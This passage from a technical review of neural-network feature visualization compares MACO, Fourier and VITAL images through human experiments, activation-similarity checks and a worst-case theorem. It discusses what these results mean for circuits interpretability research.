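The Fourier method did not differ significantly from the control group, which was shown no visualizations. In the table, its estimate is 0.26 higher in log-odds than the control group's, an odds ratio of 1.3. That difference is about twice the likely standard error, so it would be close to significant in a single test but is not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The result shows no clear benefit, but it doesn't rule one out.

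#### Is the benefit specific to deeper networks?

Fel and colleagues conclude that MACO "convincingly helps people better understand deeper models" and that the Fourier method does not. The analysis doesn't support that wording, because the odds ratios pool all three networks, including VGG16, an older network on which the Fourier method is supposed to work.

If MACO's benefit were specific to deeper networks, the effect of the visualization type would differ between networks, which is called an interaction. The researchers fitted one statistical model with an interaction and one without, then compared them using the Akaike information criterion (AIC). A closer fit lowers the AIC, each extra parameter adds 2 points, and the model with the lower score is preferred. The model without the interaction was preferred, with a score of 11481 against 11482. It assumes that MACO multiplies the odds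 by the same factor on VGG16 as on ViT.

However, a margin of one point is tiny. With four groups and three networks, the interaction needs six more parameters, which adds a 12-point penalty, so it must have improved the fit by about 11 points. A conventional test of that improvement gives a p-value of roughly 0.09. The data therefore neither demonstrate a special benefit for deeper networks nor rule one out. *Sparks of Explainability* repeats the experiment's results but leaves out the sentence about deeper models.

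ViT was the hardest network to predict. The odds of a correct answer were 1.6 times as high for ResNet50 as for ViT, and 1.4 times as high for VGG16. ResNet50 may have been slightly easier than the shallower VGG16 (p = 0.056), which doesn't fit the simple idea that deeper networks are harder to understand.

The result for ViT may not reflect its visualizations either, because the estimate includes the control group, who saw none. Some networks may produce easier trials. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this in a related two-choice task. Three of its four authors had also worked on MACO. The researchers replaced the helpful example images with images from the middle of each unit's ranking, which reveal almost nothing about what activates it. Accuracy should have dropped to 50 percent, but people were still right in 60.0 percent of trials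 for a ResNet-50 and 53.6 percent for a ViT-B/32, partly because they could work out what a unit did not respond to. An earlier ranking of the two networks reversed when their scores were measured from these baselines.

#### What participants needed to know

The experiment tested only class outputs, so success is hard to interpret. If the visualization looks like broccoli, and one copy of the photograph hides the broccoli while the other hides a plate, anyone who recognizes the vegetable can answer correctly without learning anything about the network. A group shown only the word "broccoli" might have done just as well.

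Trials in which both squares cover parts of the same object are more informative, because the participant has to know which part matters for the network's output, but the paper doesn't report them separately. Hidden channels, which have no names, would be a harder test and closer to what circuits researchers need.

The experiment also had no group that saw real photographs with high activations. It shows that MACO's images are better than no images and better than the Fourier method's, but it doesn't show that researchers should prefer them to a few well-chosen photographs.

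The statistical model allows some classes to be easier than others but assumes that MACO helps equally with all of them. With only 19 classes, three of them dog breeds, the uncertainty about other classes is probably larger than the intervals suggest.

### The limitations that the authors state

Fel and colleagues are more careful in their discussion of limitations than in some of their conclusions. They write that realistic images don't necessarily explain a network well, and that their automatic scores don't show that the images help people. They consider no score sufficient alone and recommend reading all three together, but an ordinary photograph would do well on all of them, which limits how much this helps. They also acknowledge that their benchmark could penalize an unnatural image that exposes a spurious feature.

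The researchers acknowledge earlier research in which real examples helped people more than feature visualizations did. They suggest this was because the older visualizations looked unrealistic and people saw them in isolation. MACO addresses the lack of realism, but the experiment could not test whether its visualizations help people as much as real examples do. To address the isolation, the researchers recommend combining visualizations with other methods, such as CRAFT, which finds concepts.

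The thesis *Sparks of Explainability* cautions that testing one neuron at a time may be inadvisable, and suggests repeating the experiment with directions in activation space instead, such as those from CRAFT.

Colin and colleagues have since used MACO to visualize directions found by sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Participants saw each MACO image together with nine real images that strongly activated the feature and heatmaps of where it was active. They then either clicked where they expected the feature to be in a new photograph or described the feature in words. These tasks avoid the guessing problem of a two-way choice, but everyone saw all three kinds of evidence, so the study can't show how much the MACO image contributed.

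## Whether the images show how a network treats real photographs, and what this means for circuits research

A network's weights are only numbers, so researchers can't interpret the connection between two neurons without knowing what each one responds to. Feature visualization became one of the main tools for finding this out. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) set out the programme of circuits research. A circuit is a group of neurons and the weights that connect them, and they argued that researchers can often read an understandable algorithm from it. They studied InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, the same network as in the 2017 article.

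One of their main examples is a family of neurons that detect curves, each at a different angle. They gave seven kinds of evidence:

- Feature visualizations of the neurons show curves.
- The ImageNet photographs that activate a neuron most contain curves at the expected angle.
- Artificial curves activate it, while straight lines and sharp corners do so only weakly.
- Rotating a photograph gradually silences one neuron and activates the next in the family.
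- The incoming weights combine simpler line and curve detectors along the shape of the curve.
- Later neurons that use the detectors respond to circles, spirals and other curved shapes.
- Weights that the researchers set by hand to detect curves mimic the original neurons well.

Olah and colleagues gave feature visualization a special role in this list. They argued that it establishes a causal link, because the program added everything in the picture to make the neuron fire more. Photographs alone can't do this, since a neuron that fires at pictures of dogs might respond to the snout or to the collar. For a neuron that seemed to detect dog heads, they considered a visualization plus photographs "already quite a strong argument". The pictures also served as labels in circuit diagrams, like variable names in code.

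MACO makes feature visualizations easier to read on newer networks, but an image can show a clear dog's head even if the neuron mostly responds to something else in real photographs.

### Do people learn more from synthetic images or from photographs?

One alternative to a synthetic image is a real photograph that strongly activates the same unit. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) compared the two. Ten people saw reference images for a channel of InceptionV1, then chose which of two new photographs activated the channel strongly. They were right in 92 percent of trials when the reference images were photographs, 82 percent when they were Fourier images, and close to 50 percent when there were no reference images.

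A second experiment with 23 people found a wider gap, 91 percent for photographs against 72 for visualizations. Photographs also did better when people saw only one reference image (73 percent against about 65). Experts did no better than lay people, and channels known for clear visualizations gave similar results to randomly chosen ones.

The task probably favours photographs a little. Two photographs that activate the same channel may share a background or colour scheme, so a person can match them without knowing what activates it. Borowski and colleagues anticipated a similar objection and replied that these methods are meant to explain how units behave on natural images. Their reply is reasonable, but it doesn't show whether synthetic images are better at isolating causes.

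Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this directly with the original version of the covered-square task that Fel and colleagues later adapted for MACO. Because people choose between two copies of the same photograph, matching the general scene doesn't help. Each of five groups had 50 people:

| Reference images | Correct answers |
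|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Fourier images | 67% |
| Photographs, partly blurred photographs, or a mix of photographs and Fourier images | 66 to 67% |

All four kinds of reference image helped by about the same small amount. The simple rule of choosing the copy in which the main object is least covered would have scored 63 percent. The experiment does not support the idea that synthetic images reveal causes that photographs do not.

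#### MACO's reply

One reason Fel and colleagues gave for the advantage of photographs was that people saw the older visualizations in isolation. The mixed group is evidence against this, because its members saw five photographs and four Fourier images together and did no better than people who saw only photographs. The task may have left little room for improvement, though, since even the two researchers who designed it scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the other participants.

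The other reason, that the older images looked unrealistic, is still possible. A rise from 60 to 67 percent multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 1.35, close to the 1.3 for the Fourier method in MACO's human experiment. In that experiment, MACO's odds ratios were at least 2.0, so MACO might beat photographs in a direct comparison. But Fel and colleagues tested class outputs, which people can recognize by name, while Zimmermann and colleagues tested hidden channels, so comparing the two experiments can't settle the matter.

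### Does the network process the images like photographs?

Human accuracy measures fidelity only indirectly. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) looked at activations inside the network instead. They reasoned that if a visualization of the class "cat" explains how the network recognizes cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats do in the layers leading to the output.

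They made ten Fourier images for each of ten random classes of InceptionV1. At each layer, they measured how similar the activations from two images were, using Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the values rather than their size. They then put the result on a common scale:

normalized similarity = (S_vis − S_other) / (S_same − S_other)

S_vis is the average similarity between visualizations and photographs of the same class. S_same is the similarity between two photographs of the same class, and S_other is the similarity between photographs of different classes. A score of 1 means the network processes the visualization as it would another photograph of the class. A score of 0 means the visualization is no more similar to those photographs than a photograph of another class is.

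The score was near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network. In those layers, a visualization of a cat resembled photographs of cats about as little as photographs of pizza do. The similarity rose only in the last third. Two other similarity measures gave the same result.

An ordinary change of subject matter from the training images is not enough to explain the visualizations' low scores. Geirhos and colleagues tested this with photographs from NINCO, a collection of objects that belong to none of the ImageNet classes. Except in the last few layers, two NINCO photographs of the same kind of object still activated the network much more similarly than a visualization and a photograph of its class did.

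#### How much the check proves

Geirhos and colleagues tested one method on ten classes of one network, which is too narrow a test to support their conclusion that feature visualization doesn't explain how networks process natural images. Their measure also depends on layout. The largest layer they compared has 802,816 values (64 channels at 112 by 112 positions), so two images with the same features in different places can get a low score. Photographs of one class tend to share a layout, with the object near the centre, while a visualization often repeats the object across the frame. A version of the check that ignored position would show how much of the gap comes from layout.

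The result is still a serious problem for anyone who uses a class visualization to understand the steps the network takes to recognize that class. It is weaker evidence about visualizations of a curve detector, because Geirhos and colleagues checked only visualizations of the last layer. They chose that layer because the correct meaning of each output is known there.

They recommend the check for every new visualization method, but their results cover only Fourier images and may not hold for MACO. The nearest substitute is the plausibility score, on which MACO beat the Fourier method. However, that score doesn't compare the images with photographs of other classes, so it can't rule out that a MACO image of a cat is as close to photographs of pizza as to photographs of cats.

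An image can pass the check without showing what the unit responds to. For example, a realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass even if the unit responded only to the grass. Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a model can make its visualizations misleading while barely changing its behaviour on photographs, so an outside auditor shouldn't rely on them.

### What a maximum leaves open

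Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what any such method can guarantee. Let f(x) be a unit's activation, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose a perfect visualization method finds the images with the lowest and highest activations, x_min and x_max, and those activations, f_min and f_max. A user then applies some rule to predict f(x) for other images.

A user who knows nothing else can guess the midpoint between f_min and f_max and will never be wrong by more than half the range. According to the theorem, no rule can guarantee a smaller maximum error. For every neural network f and every rule, there is another network f′ with the same two extreme images and the same two values, for which the rule is wrong by at least (f_max − f_min)/2 on some image. According to a second theorem, the user can't even be sure whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

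A one-pixel example shows why. Two units both have their lowest activation, 0, for a black pixel and their highest, 1, for a white one, but for a mid-grey pixel one unit's activation is 0.01 and the other's is 0.99. Their visualizations are identical, so a prediction for grey based on them must be the same for both units, and it will be wrong by at least 0.49 for at least one.

This is a statement about the worst case and doesn't mean that visualizations usually mislead. The 82 percent accuracy that Borowski and colleagues measured suggests that visualizations of units in InceptionV1 are often more informative than the worst case. However, their task used photographs from the two extremes, which are the easiest to tell apart. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how often training produces the bad cases.

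The limit also applies to MACO, which gives less information than the theorem assumes because its image is at best the most strongly activating one among images with average magnitudes. A set of strongly activating photographs has the same limitation, so the theorem doesn't favor photographs over MACO. Both methods leave out images with middling activations, and the theorem is a reason to test those.

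### VITAL and the low scores for MACO

VITAL (Görgün et al., 2025) makes an image whose activations have the same distribution as those of real photographs, instead of looking for the strongest activation. To visualize a class, the program records each channel's activations at several layers for 50 training photographs. It sorts each channel's values, averages the sorted lists over the photographs, and changes the image until its sorted values match these averages.

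For example, suppose a channel has the values (5, 0, 2) at three positions of the image and the averaged list from the photographs is (0, 1, 3). The largest value should become 3, the smallest 0 and the middle one 1, so the target is (3, 0, 1). A feature can therefore appear anywhere in the image, but not much more often than it does in the photographs.

Görgün and colleagues then gave each finished image to the network it was meant to explain and counted how often that network classified it as intended. They also tested the images on CLIP, a separate model that matches pictures with text. The table shows the results as percentages for images 224 pixels wide.

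| Visualized network | Same network: MACO | Same network: Fourier | Same network: VITAL | CLIP: MACO | CLIP: Fourier | CLIP: VITAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 29.43 | 21.30 | 99.90 | 12.87 | 6.73 | 66.62 |
| ConvNeXt | 66.07 | 60.07 | 99.97 | 7.20 | 2.77 | 63.53 |
| DenseNet121 | 9.20 | 15.53 | 99.93 | 9.33 | 4.87 | 58.70 |
| ViT-L-16 | 44.33 | 25.30 | 99.80 | 3.93 | 1.67 | 68.17 |
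| ViT-L-32 | 24.87 | 17.03 | 89.60 | 17.53 | 10.30 | 55.97 |

Fewer than a third of MACO's images for ResNet50 convinced ResNet50 itself. On DenseNet121, MACO did worse than the Fourier method.

#### Why the results differ from MACO's own

These figures are hard to reconcile with the transfer scores in MACO's paper, where six other classifiers recognized an average of 91 percent of the images for ResNetV2. The network versions, software and optimizer differed. The images were also 224 pixels wide instead of 512, so the average crop, given as 25 percent, shrinks from 128 pixels to 56 if that percentage refers to width.

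When Görgün and colleagues made MACO images 1,024 pixels wide, they found them easier to read, but ResNet50's accuracy on them fell from 29.43 to 2.10 percent. MACO optimizes crops of an image, while the test uses the whole image, where every detail reaches the network at a smaller scale. This mismatch can't be the full explanation, since it also affected the original transfer test.

Another result suggests that the settings didn't suit the older methods. For 90 hidden neurons of ResNet50, Görgün and colleagues compared activations on synthetic images with activations on the 50 photographs that activated each neuron most strongly. MACO images produced the higher activation in only about 26 percent of pairings, and Fourier images in 31 percent. Methods that maximize activation should normally produce higher activations than photographs do, and Geirhos and colleagues found much higher activations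 for Fourier images than for photographs in a ResNet-50. The 29.43 percent is therefore better evidence of how sensitive MACO is to its settings than of its best performance. Researchers who use MACO can run the same test on their own images before interpreting them.

#### A comparison with matched settings

Görgün and colleagues made the Fourier images in this study with MACO's crops, noise and learning rate, not with the 2017 recipe. They removed only the fixed magnitudes. This is close to the comparison missing from MACO's ablation, which couldn't separate the effect of fixing the magnitudes from that of the crops.

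With the other settings matched, fixing the magnitudes improved accuracy on four of the five networks and raised CLIP's accuracy by a factor of 1.7 to 2.6 on all five, so the constraint itself seems to help somewhat. The comparison may exaggerate the benefit, because the matched learning rate of 1.0 suits phases but is 20 times the rate in the 2017 recipe. CLIP still recognized fewer than a fifth of MACO's images for every network.

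#### What people made of the images

In a study with 58 volunteers, VITAL's images did better than MACO's on three tasks. Participants rated how well an image matched a class name, rated how well an image of a hidden neuron matched photographs that activate it, and described a class image in their own words. The third task is the most convincing evidence of readability because participants had no hints about the answer. The second task favours VITAL because VITAL builds its images from the activations of photographs like the ones shown.

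Görgün and colleagues also ran a smaller version of the covered-square task with 42 people. For class outputs, accuracy was 100 percent with VITAL, 92.86 with MACO and 90.48 with the Fourier method. For hidden neurons, it was 95.24, 88.89 and 87.30 percent. The gap between MACO and the Fourier method is consistent with one answer in 42 for classes and two in 126 for neurons, far too small to confirm the clear advantage that Fel and colleagues found. Accuracy was high for every method, so the questions may have been too easy to show a difference.

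#### Where VITAL's content comes from

VITAL uses no image generator, but its reference photographs raise the same doubt as a learned prior. If most photographs of a class include grass, matching their activations will tend to produce grass, whether or not the class output depends on it. In an experiment by Görgün and colleagues, the choice of photographs strongly affected the result. Adding 20 photographs from outside the class to the reference set changed the generated images enough that CLIP's accuracy on them dropped from 66.62 to 47.30 percent, yet ResNet50 still recognized 99.93 percent of them.

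VITAL partly remedies this for hidden neurons by weighting each activation by an estimate of how much it contributed to the neuron under study. This suppresses backgrounds that merely occur alongside the right feature. The main class results don't use these weights. When Görgün and colleagues tried them on a class of mushroom, only the cap remained, and they describe a trade-off between a picture that is easy to interpret and one faithful to the model's reasoning. VITAL's near-perfect accuracy therefore comes from the version that favors readability.

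VITAL's approach also makes the check of Geirhos and colleagues a less useful test of fidelity. An ordinary photograph passes the check by definition, so a method that copies the activations of photographs can improve its score without revealing anything about what is necessary to activate a unit.

### What circuits researchers can still rely on

This evidence mainly matters when a picture is used to establish what a neuron means. The causal argument in *Zoom In* is correct about the synthetic image, because the optimization added its content to raise the activation. But the same content may not drive the neuron in photographs. People who saw synthetic images were no better at predicting how covering part of a photograph would affect the neuron than people who saw other photographs.

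MACO weakens the argument further, because its fixed magnitudes put fine detail into every image. A researcher who sees fine fur in a MACO image can't assume that the detail helps activate the neuron.

Visualizations are one of seven arguments for curve detectors in that study, and the other six don't depend on them. Artificial curves, rotated photographs and the hand-built circuit all test what the neurons do, and the network's weights are the same whatever the visualizations show.

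Labels are more likely to be wrong in higher layers, because the additional tests take more work there and a researcher may rely on just a feature visualization and a few photographs. A wrong label also leads to wrong claims about the neuron's connections. Even if the weight between two neurons is exactly right, "this eye detector excites that dog detector" is false if the first neuron doesn't detect eyes.

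Photographs also have weaknesses as evidence. Those that activate a neuron most strongly show only the top of its activation range, and features that usually occur together are hard to separate. A researcher can separate them by covering an eye, moving it, or pasting it onto another background, and measuring the change in activation. Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommend using visualizations to explore a network, not to confirm a hypothesis, and always together with other methods.

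Some neurons also respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues described one in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and called such neurons a major challenge for circuits research. MACO has the same difficulty on newer networks. Görgün and colleagues show MACO images of ResNet50 channels that mix unrelated things, such as a burrito and a dog's body, or a mattress and a racing car. They separated these subjects by grouping the photographs that activate each channel and making one VITAL image per group. Fel's thesis suggests switching from single neurons to directions in activation space, but the resulting images would still need to be tested on photographs.
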